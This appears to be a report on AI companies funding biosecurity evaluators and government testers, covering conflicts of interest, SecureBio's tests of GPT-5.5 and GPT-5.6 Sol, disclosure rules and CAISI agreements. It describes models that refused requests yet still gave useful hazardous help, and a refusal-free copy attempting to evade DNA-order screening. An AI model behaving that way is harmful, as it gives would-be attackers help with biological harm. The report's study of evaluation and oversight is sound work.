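# Industry-funded AI biosecurity partnerships: benefits, conflicts of interest and accountability

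## What these partnerships are and why they raise a conflict of interest

In industry-funded AI biosecurity partnerships, AI companies pay for, supply or join work meant to protect the public from biological threats. Biosecurity means preventing, detecting and responding to harmful biological agents, especially those made or released deliberately. Most of the companies are frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general AI models. Their partners include governments, national laboratories, non-profit organisations, start-ups and university researchers. The companies' models may make biological misuse easier, and the same companies fund, equip or commission many of the people who measure that danger and defend against it.

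Biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind reviews suspicious activity on the company's models, gives the standard example in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026): the information that goes into a bioweapon also goes into an antidote or a vaccine. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) lists dual-use abilities such as reasoning over biological data, predicting chemical reactions and guiding laboratory experiments. These abilities help drug researchers, but they might also help someone with little training recreate a known threat. Removing them all from a model would stop it from helping the researchers too, so companies rely on safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals, filters and account monitoring. To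 decide how strong the safeguards must be, a company needs to estimate uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise use.

### How large the danger is

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, was the first model the company treated as "High" in biology under its Preparedness Framework, its in-house rules for grading dangerous capabilities. OpenAI switched on stronger safeguards at the same time. Treating a model as High is a precautionary decision and does not establish that the model has helped anyone towards a weapon.

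Some people outside the companies expect trouble soon. In The Irish Times, Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, which develops tests of AI ability in virology and other fields, anticipates a shock in biology like the one that Anthropic's Mythos model gave to cybersecurity earlier in 2026. He thinks a large bioweapon incident is possible within a year. The concrete cases behind such warnings are indirect evidence. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found that Boko Haram militants had used several companies' AI tools for combat operations and for designing explosives, which is evidence of intent and habit but not of biological skill. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that several specialists cite as the kind of group AI might assist, killed 13 people in Tokyo in 1995 with sarin, a chemical rather than a biological agent. In biology itself, Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports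 that Stanford University and the Arc Institute used specialised genome models to compose complete genomes, and that 16 of the designs became working viruses that kill *E. coli* bacteria. The result is striking, but it came from expert laboratories and gives little idea of what a novice could do.

The size of the risk is in dispute, and not only between companies and their critics. OpenAI notes that physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one. Sella Nevo, who directs the Center on AI, Security, and Technology at the research organisation RAND, admits that nobody knows exactly how fast these capabilities will advance or who will first exploit them, but he still wants preventive measures built now. Written tests also differ from laboratory work. The Hewlett Foundation, a charity that does not develop AI, has given $3.4 million to Stephen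 Turner and colleagues at the University of Virginia to study how well benchmark scores track real laboratory ability, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*. A laboratory trial with novices, conducted with industry funding, has examined this difference more directly.

Many of those who estimate the danger have a stake in the answer, which can bias them towards a high or a low estimate. A developer loses sales if a high estimate delays a model, while a company that builds defences gains from alarm. PYMNTS's *OpenAI-Backed Valthos Raises $30 Million to Combat AI-Enabled Biological Threats* reports that Valthos, a biodefence start-up, claimed when announcing the funding that it is now faster to weaponise biology than to advance new cures. The OpenAI Startup Fund is among its investors.

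### Why companies and public bodies need each other

An AI company needs specialists to tell whether a biology quiz it writes for its model covers the steps that would actually hold an attacker back. OpenAI brought in experts on bioweapons and bioterrorism to shape its understanding of the threat, and people with master's degrees and doctorates in biology to create and check its test data. It then had specialists try to break its safeguards. Companies also use external evaluators, which are outside organisations that test a model's capabilities or safeguards. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tests models before their public release.

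National laboratories contribute laboratory space, equipment and trained staff. Buntz (2024) explains in *Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI to test genAI-based biological threats* that OpenAI wanted a joint study with Los Alamos, announced in 2024, because written exercises do not fully capture the practical skill of laboratory work. The model in the study, GPT-4o, could take in images and speech, so a user might point a camera at an unfamiliar set-up and ask what had gone wrong. The researchers planned to test how much the model helped people carry out a procedure and fix problems with it, using harmless stand-in tasks and materials. Governments can also contribute secret knowledge about past weapons programmes and present adversaries, which a company cannot get just by hiring people.

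The main government testers are CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and UK AISI, the UK AI Security Institute. Neither makes frontier models, so both depend on developers for access to unreleased models, which exist only on the developers' systems. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI unreleased models for testing (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gold that CAISI has fewer people, technical staff and computing resources than the large companies, and that the partnerships could ease the shortage.

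AI companies and the biologists and public testers they work with depend on each other, though not equally. A company that falls out with one group of biologists can look for another, but a public tester has no other source for the company's unreleased model, so it must keep the company's goodwill unless a law requires the company to provide access. Governments are also customers of these companies. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) lists a $200 million Defense Department pilot and deployments at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories among OpenAI's government business.

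### How the partnerships grew and what forms they take

The partnerships began with voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023, which included outside testing for biological and other risks. That month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body. The Los Alamos study followed in July 2024, and OpenAI's first High classification in biology a year later. The OpenAI Startup Fund's stake in Valthos became public in October 2025. In November OpenAI led a $15 million round for Red Queen Bio, another biodefence start-up, according to TechRider.ro's *OpenAI va investi într-un startup care are ca scop blocarea actorilor*, citing Reuters. The sums grew much larger in 2026. In May OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense to give vetted developers sponsored use of GPT-Rosalind, its life-sciences model. By July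 Google DeepMind counted more than 15 partnerships in its own programme, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*. Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit tied to the company, was finalising more than $130 million in grants and expected to invest $25 billion in the years ahead. The grants cover cybersecurity, model safety and young people as well as biology, and the $25 billion also covers research on curing diseases. In October the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' contribution is credits and model access rather than cash, according to Stan (2026) in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*.

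These totals combine money with in-kind contributions, which are goods or services given instead of money, here mostly model use, computing and staff time. Model credits let recipients use a company's models without paying, up to a set amount, and companies usually value the credits at list price. Trusted access lets users whom the company has vetted use a model, or abilities that it withholds from the public. Cash can also come from several donors at once. For example, the AI Safety Fund gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees in one round, after calls for proposals in biosecurity and three other fields, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

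| Form of support | What the company gives and the partner gets | What the partner gives and the company gets | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing fee | Payment, and a model to examine before release | Findings on dangerous abilities or weak safeguards, and an outside name to cite | Pre-release assessment by an external evaluator |
| Government agreement | Unreleased models and staff time | Tests that draw on government science and security expertise | CAISI with Google, Microsoft and xAI |
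| Pooled research fund | Money, joined with that of other donors | Research and tools that the whole industry can use | AI Safety Fund |
| Grant | Money for a stated purpose, without ownership | Defensive work, and public credit for supporting it | OpenAI Foundation to SecureBio |
| Equity investment | Capital | Shares, and so a claim on future profits | OpenAI in Red Queen Bio |
| Credits and trusted access | Model use, restricted abilities and technical help | Public demonstrations of the model's worth, and experience with expert users | Rosalind Biodefense |

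### What counts as a conflict of interest

The standard definitions of a conflict of interest come from medicine, where drug companies have long paid for research on their own products. Dennis Thompson wrote in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993) that a conflict exists where a professional's judgement about a primary interest, such as sound research, "tends to be unduly influenced" by a secondary one, such as money (quoted in Spevick, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, 2003). A US Institute of Medicine committee built on this in 2009, defining a conflict of interest in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of such influence.

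Because the committee defines a conflict of interest as a risk rather than a tendency, a conflict exists whether or not anyone gives in to it. Pointing one out therefore does not accuse anyone of bias, and proving bias requires separate evidence. Secondary interests such as income, promotion and recognition are legitimate, but they become a problem when they outweigh the primary interest. The committee's members explained that rules focus on money because it is easier to measure and regulate than other interests, not because it corrupts more. They added that small gifts may influence decisions and that people may not notice this influence on themselves.

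An evaluator's primary interest is an accurate account of what a model can do, while its secondary interests include winning the next contract and getting early access to the next model. An official's secondary interests can include career prospects. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that Matt Clifford, formerly the British Prime Minister's AI adviser, now leads international affairs at Anthropic and welcomed the AI Biosecurity Lab on its behalf. Whether or not such prospects influenced Clifford, moves like his give other officials a reason to stay on good terms with a company.

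Scientists questioned about their funding often reply that others should judge their results, not their finances. The committee answered that most people who rely on a result cannot judge it, and that those who can may do so only after the damage has occurred. Both points are stronger in biosecurity than in medicine. The details of a test may be an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if published, so fewer outsiders can check the work. And an underestimate of the danger might become apparent only through an attack.

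A conflict of interest can belong to a person or to a whole organisation. The Institute of Medicine's *Institutional Conflicts of Interest* (2009) defines an institutional conflict as one that arises when an organisation's own finances, or those of its senior officials, put its main decisions at risk of undue influence. Gifts and grants from companies can create such a conflict. OpenAI's investment in Red Queen Bio involved both kinds. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a board member, Nicole Seligman, received shares because they had earlier invested in Helix Nano, the company from which Red Queen Bio grew. OpenAI's leadership took no part in approving the deal, and directors without a conflict reviewed it with the compliance chief. Such recusal and review are the usual remedy for an individual conflict, but they do not address the start-up's incentive to please an investor whose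 models create part of the demand for its work.

Institutional conflicts are harder to police than those of individual researchers. Someone with no stake in a researcher's outside income can review it, but an organisation's leaders usually benefit from the money they would have to question. Refusing that money can also be expensive for an organisation that depends on it. The American Academy of Family Physicians, a US doctors' association, expected about $34 million of its $80 million budget for 2006–2007 to come from the drug industry, and estimated that giving up all industry money would add about $600 to each member's annual dues. One partial remedy is a firewall, which separates staff, budgets and decisions and is meant to stop money for one part of an organisation from influencing another. SecureBio relies on one between its OpenAI Foundation grant and its model testing. In 2009, the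 committee found no systematic research on institutional conflicts or on the effects of policies against them.

### Four questions about any partnership

The term "industry-funded" covers partnerships with very different weaknesses. It helps to ask separately who pays and who controls access, publication and the choice of subject, because a partnership can be sound in one of these respects and weak in another.

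Payment is the easiest to trace, but it can mislead when considered alone. Taxpayers fund CAISI, yet its pre-release work depends on companies providing their models, so access needs to be assessed separately. An evaluator that takes no fee may still soften a report for fear of losing early access to the next model, and a research team that has built its tools around one company's system has a similar reason to hold back criticism. Qualified applicants anywhere in the world can ask to join Rosalind Biodefense, but OpenAI decides who qualifies.

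Publication is the hardest of the four to judge from outside. The Institute of Medicine's committee distinguished conflicts of interest from conflicts of obligation, in which two legitimate duties collide. A biologist who has found a way around a model's safeguards has a duty to give the public an honest account and a duty to withhold details that would help an attacker. These duties conflict, and withholding the details is often the right choice. But a company may want the same details withheld because they embarrass it, and a reader of the published report cannot tell which motive led to the omission. It therefore matters who decides what to withhold, and whether anyone without a stake can see the full version.

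A donor's control over what gets studied can matter even when every published result is correct. Credits pay only for work that uses the model, which favours problems that AI can help solve, and OpenAI says it is especially interested in projects where advanced AI can improve the speed, quality or scale of defensive research. Cash can fund a wider range of work. Zaremba's plans for the OpenAI Foundation include protective equipment and indoor air cleaning, neither of which requires a language model. In both cases the donor decides which defences come first, and a donor that sells AI models has little commercial reason to fund research into whether it should release them more slowly.

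## Companies paying outside experts to test their models

A pre-release assessment tests a model before the public can use it. In biology, evaluators mostly give the model written questions and computer tasks, score its answers, and have specialists question it at length. The result applies only to the set-up tested. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes in its plan for a working group on biological evaluations that this set-up includes the instructions, settings, tools and safeguards around the model as well as the model itself. If a developer supplies only a heavily guarded version, the evaluator may record weak performance from a very capable model. The developer's terms of access can therefore affect the findings.

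### How a developer commissions a test

The developer usually decides whether an outside assessment of an unreleased model happens, because no one else can provide the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) presents outside tests as a complement to a company's internal ones. According to the report, outside tests can help "in appropriate contexts" to confirm safety claims, add methodological independence or supply extra expertise.

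OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work that the company commissions. First, some organisations run their own tests on an early version of a model. Second, others review the methods and evidence behind OpenAI's own tests. They did this for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI had retrained a version of it so that the company could estimate the worst an attacker could do with the model. Third, individual specialists try their own scenarios and rate the answers. For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, biologists used a version that answers any request and estimated how much it would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. SecureBio, which works for several developers, runs its own evaluations and chooses the methods.

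OpenAI has published sample passages from its contracts with outside testers, who all sign non-disclosure agreements. Testers may use their work for non-commercial research and academic publication if OpenAI approves the text in writing and they reveal none of its confidential information without advance written permission. Confidential information includes the terms of the contract, the outputs of unreleased models, and the testers' own results from using those models. OpenAI says it reviews drafts to protect confidentiality and check factual accuracy.

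The definition of an unreleased model covers individual versions and snapshots, so a test snapshot that never becomes the public product could remain confidential after the launch. Pre-release evaluators usually work on such snapshots. On a plain reading, they need OpenAI's consent to publish those results even after the finished model is released. One of the sample passages ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then newer models will probably have replaced the one tested.

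OpenAI offers to pay every outside assessor with money, credits for its models, or both, though some decline because of their own policies. OpenAI states that payment never depends on the result, which rules out the most direct form of pressure, but an evaluator may still hope for another contract.

### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5, which are saved versions of a model still in development, from 2 to 9 April 2026. The biological content filter, a separate system that blocks hazardous requests, was off throughout, but the checkpoints still had their refusal training.

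SecureBio gave the later checkpoint four question-and-answer tests. The checkpoint scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory work. No human specialist who had taken the test scored higher, though specialists often answer only some of the questions. In two further evaluations, the model used software tools to complete biological tasks on a computer. It performed strongly but did not surpass other leading models. Three biologists with doctorates also spent about 22 hours in total questioning the two checkpoints. That is enough time to find patterns in a model's behaviour, but not to explore every field in which it might help an attacker.

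SecureBio's most serious criticism was that the model sometimes declined a request but still gave useful help with it. SecureBio saw this in both sets of computer tasks and in its specialists' conversations. Anyone who only counted refusals would therefore have overestimated the protection they gave.

OpenAI's safety report on the model, *GPT-5.5*, describes the safeguards at release as the company's strongest to date. This account and SecureBio's can both be right, because SecureBio tested the model without its content filter, which might have blocked some of the answers that the trained refusals let through. SecureBio warned that its comparison with GPT-5.4, which was tested with the filters on, allowed no clear conclusion about how accurately GPT-5.5 would refuse in public use. It also did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around the safeguards.

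OpenAI covered SecureBio's costs, according to Jeff Kaufman, who leads SecureBio's other division, Detection. The OpenAI Foundation was considering a grant to that division at the time. Kaufman considers the report the strongest evidence that money did not soften the testing, and he calls the safeguards illusory on the benchmarks concerned. SecureBio's testers used milder words in their opening summary, where they described the refusals as relatively robust and noted that the model regularly steered users towards safer answers. The finding about refusals that still contained help comes later, in the detailed results.

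Kaufman's evidence shows that SecureBio published an unwelcome finding about OpenAI, which had paid for the work. It cannot show whether SecureBio would have stated the finding more prominently or more bluntly without the payment. That would require a comparison with unpaid evaluators who had tested the same model on the same terms. SecureBio's report gives the dates of access and the state of the filter but does not mention the payment, so readers of the report could not have taken it into account.

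### What changed with GPT-5.6 Sol

SecureBio's next assessment of an OpenAI flagship model had a broader scope. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a public summary of a longer technical document, covers a model that OpenAI released to a limited group of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026.

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Versions supplied | Two checkpoints | Several checkpoints, including a likely launch version and a copy of it without refusals |
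| Access period | 2–9 April 2026 | No dates in the public summary |
| Content filter during pre-release tests | Off | Off |
| Trained refusals | Present | Present in the launch version, absent in the copy |
| Test of the safeguards in use | None before release | After the limited release |
| Who paid | OpenAI, according to Kaufman; not stated in the report | Not stated in the public summary |

SecureBio could learn much more with the copy without refusals. In April, GPT-5.5 refused so many of the tasks in a protein-design test that SecureBio found it difficult to draw conclusions from the few it completed. In the Sol assessment, the launch version refused a task about evading the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. The copy attempted the task and set a new high score, though SecureBio judged that the copy's approach would be inconvenient for an attacker to carry out.

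OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, while SecureBio kept control of its methods. Such advice is useful because a developer knows its model best and a clumsy test can make a capable model look weak. The evaluator also has to test things the developer has not thought of.

SecureBio tested Sol's safeguards with a set of prompts called BioTIER. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* divides the prompts into those a model should refuse for everyone, those it should answer only for verified researchers, and harmless ones it should always answer. SecureBio has run the test on 52 models from 10 developers, so readers can compare companies. Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90%. SecureBio made this unfavourable result public, as it had others. However,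 it ran the test after the limited release, so the result could not have influenced OpenAI's decision to begin that release.

For the later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* cites internal and external jailbreak testing, meaning attempts to make a model ignore its safeguards. OpenAI also retested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Such testing addresses a gap that SecureBio acknowledged in its GPT-5.5 report. But a developer's statement that outsiders took part is weaker evidence than the outsiders' own report, because the developer chooses how to describe their findings.

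### Who can remove findings from a report

Under SecureBio's published principles, a developer sees the draft before publication and can point out confidential business information, which SecureBio then removes. SecureBio itself withholds information hazards. It identifies them by using the BioTIER list of prompts that models should refuse, by consulting people in universities, civil society and government, or both. Developers may not remove results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. If SecureBio removes anything, it tells readers whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

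These principles are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's sample contract, which requires written approval and treats the results as confidential. SecureBio may have negotiated better terms, but outsiders cannot easily find out because the sample contract also makes its own terms confidential. A lack of public complaints about suppressed findings would be weak evidence that no company has suppressed any, since an evaluator bound by such terms might be unable to describe a dispute without breaking its agreement.

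The AI companies have discussed common guidelines for what to publish through their industry body. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides information from biological tests into three levels:

- **Public:** the research question, the general method, the models tested, example tasks, the main findings and the study's limitations.
- **Trusted networks:** detailed threat scenarios, in-depth methods and detailed interpretation, which governments, other developers and selected researchers may see.
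- **Private:** specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test sets, which only those responsible for dealing with the risk should see.

A test's result can move some information to a more restricted level. For example, a company might normally name the model it tested but withhold the name if the test uncovered a serious weakness. Information about a weakness can become less restricted once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. The Forum also reports that some experts think a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability calls for more openness than usual, because others need to check it. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk.

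There are good safety reasons for this, but the public may learn least about the most worrying results, and a company could use the same rule to avoid embarrassment. The Forum takes a precautionary approach, in which information should circulate more widely only when there is high confidence that it will do no harm. According to a summary by UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute instead argues for maximum transparency, with selective withholding of items such as hazardous data and jailbreak methods. The two approaches might lead to similar reports in clear cases. In doubtful cases, the default under the Forum's rule is to withhold, whereas under the Canadian rule anyone who wants to withhold information must justify doing so.

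### The rules evaluators set for themselves

SecureBio belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum and helped write the forum's AEF-1 standard. SecureBio describes how it applies the standard in five areas: enough access and resources, limits on conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods and results, and protection of sensitive information.

SecureBio asks developers for a version of the model as close as possible to the one the public will use, and for another without filters or safety training. It promises to disclose which versions it received and to tell readers if they were inadequate. It asks some for-profit developers to cover its costs and takes no payment for other engagements. It refuses any funding that depends on the results, and no developer may have organisational or financial control over its assessments. SecureBio also promises to disclose its funding,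 or the lack of it, in every public report. The GPT-5.5 report contains no such disclosure. This may be because the current text of the principles, which refers to the Sol assessment, is more recent than that report. Even so, the omission shows why readers need a funding statement in each report and not just in a general policy.

SecureBio has further rules to stop developers from preparing for its tests. It keeps some tasks private and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on tasks that others have seen. A much better score on the shared tasks would suggest that they were in the model's training data. SecureBio also puts distinctive strings of text into its tests to trace leaks, gives developers only summary scores, and forbids them to train on its material. These precautions matter because SecureBio sells access to its tests. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in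 *2025 in Review* that its AI division has licensed evaluations to several frontier AI companies, which gives it a steadier income than single projects.

According to the same review, several developers used the division's training data and lists of dangerous topics to decide what to remove from their models' training material. The review also lists a long-term grant to the division from the funder Coefficient Giving, grants from the industry's own forum, and contracts with CAISI and the EU's AI Office. This range of work and funding makes the division less dependent on any one company. But an evaluator that has helped design a model's safeguards may later have to judge its own work. Financial auditors treat this as a conflict separate from the size of the fee, and disclosing only the fee would not reveal it.

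Apollo Research, an evaluator that tests AI models for deception and related risks, sets different limits on funding. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that Apollo generally asks clients for a fair market price. Like SecureBio, Apollo accepts no fee that depends on the outcome. It also refuses other grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from work on that company's models.

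The case for Apollo's rule is that a fee buys a defined piece of work, whereas a grant can leave the recipient grateful and hoping for renewal without any clear service in return. The rule is also easy for outsiders to understand. It can be costly, though, for an organisation such as SecureBio, which does other kinds of biosecurity work and may find few other donors for it. It is also unclear how the rule would treat money from a foundation tied to an AI company, or from a fund that several companies pay into. SecureBio instead relies on its firewall, which covers grants to Detection but not testing fees, because those go directly to the division that does the testing.

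Both evaluators wrote their own policies, and SecureBio helped write AEF-1, the outside standard it follows. SecureBio describes what it does to comply with AEF-1 but mentions no inspection by anyone else. The rules are still useful because they allow others to catch an evaluator breaking them. They work best when compliance is publicly visible, as with a funding statement. It is much harder for an outsider to check whether an evaluator kept a promise to control the analysis.

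### What the STREAM standard lets a reader check

Many AI companies have promised to strengthen safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, has pointed out that these commitments depend on accurate evaluations. Readers can judge an evaluation's accuracy only if they know its methods, which company reports often leave out. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting this information, starting with benchmarks for chemical and biological risks. The team included staff from SecureBio and the evaluator METR, and consulted 23 experts, some from frontier AI companies.

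STREAM's checklist has six groups of questions. A reader checks whether the report explains:

1. which threat the test concerns, and what score would indicate a dangerous ability or its absence;
2. how many questions there were, who wrote the marking criteria, and how people or models applied them;
3. which version of the model took the test, which safeguards were active, and what the testers did to draw out its best performance;
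4. the typical scores, the uncertainty and the number of runs;
5. how humans performed on the same test, or why there is no human comparison;
6. how the results support the overall conclusion, what would have disproved it, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements over what the results meant.

Each group addresses a way a correct number can mislead. A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, that it refused to use it, or that the testers did not try very hard. The third group helps a reader tell these apart. The fifth covers who the experts were and how they took the test, because a claim that a model beats experts means little without those details. The answer to the question about time before release can show whether the company could realistically have acted on what it learned.

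McCaslin and colleagues turned the checklist into a scoring scheme and illustrated it with a stylised report. SecureBio's account of GPT-5.5 gives an idea of how the scheme works on a real report. SecureBio reports the state of the filter, the form of the questions, the margins of error and a comparison with human specialists. It gives the number of questions for its virology and advanced biology tests, but not in its descriptions of the tests on molecular biology and human pathogens. Its conclusion is also hard to test, because SecureBio writes that the model's potential to help experts plan "remains a critical biosecurity consideration" without naming a score that would have led it to a different conclusion.

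McCaslin and colleagues recommend a form of attestation for details that would be dangerous to publish. The developer leaves the details out of its public report, shows them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and publishes that party's statement. This partly addresses the problem of motive, because someone other than the developer has seen what is missing, but it works only if the third party is free to express dissatisfaction.

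STREAM is designed to measure only the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test or of the judgement about risk, so a company can report a poor test clearly and still do well on the checklist. The checklist also has no question about who paid the evaluator, who selected it or how long it had access to the model. The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers do not list funding either. A report could therefore follow both sets of guidelines without disclosing a conflict of interest.

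### Whether fees or access create more pressure

The simplest criticism of these arrangements is that companies should not pay those who judge their products. After SecureBio announced the OpenAI Foundation's grant, one critic told Kaufman that making evaluations depend on payments from AI companies was harmful in itself, and that disclosure did not make it better. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that charitable donations have sustained independent assessment across the field but are unpredictable and too small. It proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum convening its founding members and providing the initial money.

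Kaufman accepts that fees create a bad incentive. He considers them a closer tie than the grant to his division, because no firewall separates the testers from the fee. But he worries far more that companies choose who gets access and on what terms, which gives even an evaluator that charges nothing a reason to stay friendly with them.

OpenAI's terms support him on this point. Assessors who decline payment still sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI still reviews what they publish, so refusing the fee removes only one reason to please the company. The known limits on SecureBio's results, all of which it disclosed, also came from its access to the model. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for eight days, the model's refusals limited what it could conclude from one of its tests, and it could not compare the model fairly with GPT-5.4 because the normal filter was absent.

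Such limits appear to be common. Kaufman's impression is that developers often give testers little time because they want to release quickly, or supply a model only with its safeguards on, so that testers cannot measure its underlying abilities. He is not close to the testing division, so this is informed hearsay. However, McCaslin and colleagues draw on published sources to describe evaluators working under intense time pressure and reports that give results only for models with safeguards on. Such results may understate how dangerous the models would be once someone found a way around the safeguards.

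Still, comparing fees with access is not quite fair, because the influence of a fee is harder to detect. Limits on access leave traces, such as a date range or a high rate of refusals. A fee might lead only to a slightly gentler adjective or a criticism placed further down in the report, and nobody could prove the cause. Kaufman himself thinks the real danger is that testers will slowly become more generous without anyone asking them to. He also has an interest in the question, since his division receives money from OpenAI's foundation and treating access as the bigger problem makes funding look less troubling. That does not make him wrong, and he publicly raised the problem of testing fees when he could have kept quiet.

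The two pressures are difficult to separate because the same company controls both. An evaluator that loses access to a developer's unreleased models also loses the fee for testing them, and perhaps a customer for its licences. That loss would be more serious for an evaluator with more staff, and SecureBio's AI division tripled in size in 2025. A common fund would protect an evaluator's income if it annoyed one client, but would not oblige that client to share its next model. A fund started by the industry's own forum would also need safeguards against its members' influence. Guaranteed access would leave the financial pressure in place if companies could still choose which evaluator to hire, since they might prefer a lenient one.

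Companies also have legitimate reasons to restrict access. A model without refusals would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and every outside tester adds another place it could leak from. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, recommends that security concerns should not hinder safety-critical evaluation and that the field should agree on common levels of access. The paper discloses that Google, itself an AI company, supported the project.

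On present evidence, Kaufman is right that access is a tighter constraint than fees, at least on what evaluators can find out. Fees may matter more for how evaluators report their findings, and better disclosure would help readers allow for that. Disclosure would do little for an evaluator that had too little time with a model or received the wrong version. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Free access would save evaluators the cost of using a model, but its value for biological testing would still depend on the version supplied and the time allowed.

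## Agreements with governments and national laboratories

A government tester is publicly funded, so it doesn't need a developer's fee, but it still needs access to the developer's unreleased model. In return, the developer gets tests that can draw on classified knowledge, and it can tell the public that the government has examined its product.

### What the agreements provide

CAISI has had testing partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. It had renegotiated both by May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined. All five companies take part voluntarily, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, and CAISI examines their models for biological, chemical and cyber risks.

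CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the US Commerce Department. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI can test models before and after release and in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. This looks like better access than SecureBio had to GPT-5.5, which still refused many of SecureBio's requests. But the announcement doesn't mention how long CAISI has access to each model, or how often developers leave the safeguards on.

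The announcement also leaves out the legal form of the agreements. By contrast, CAISI's partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, is known to be a CRADA, a contract that lets the government and a company do research together. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the partnership produced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions on which Scale scored about 30 models. Models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as dual-use. The government chose chemistry as the subject and Scale built the test. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the company could easily build more tests in any field the government cares about, so in this case the company is the one hoping for more work from CAISI.

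CAISI had about $15 million for 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*: $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year government loan. UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. NIST's announcement mentions no fee paid by either side, so the developers appear to contribute only in kind.

UK AISI also gets models before they launch. Microsoft announced an agreement with it in May 2026, similar to its American one, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. The British and American institutes have a memorandum of understanding to share research and model testing.

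### Who can delay a release

Neither institute can stop a company from releasing a model. Transformer notes that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to CAISI, and that UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers.

Other parts of the US government can restrict or delay models, and they did so in 2026. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but according to Transformer, those tests had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The government can therefore delay a model without relying on its own testers, and no one has to act on a danger the testers find.

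UK AISI has more visible influence on the companies than CAISI. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found but none that CAISI found, though CAISI may have reported its findings privately. Transformer argues for a stronger CAISI and discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also supports SecureBio's AI division.

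### What reaches the public

CAISI published assessments of models until June 2026, when administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told it to stop while the government implemented a new executive order on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued testing internally. The White House had already told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements. A week after the signing, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the page was gone. Officials gave no reason at the time.

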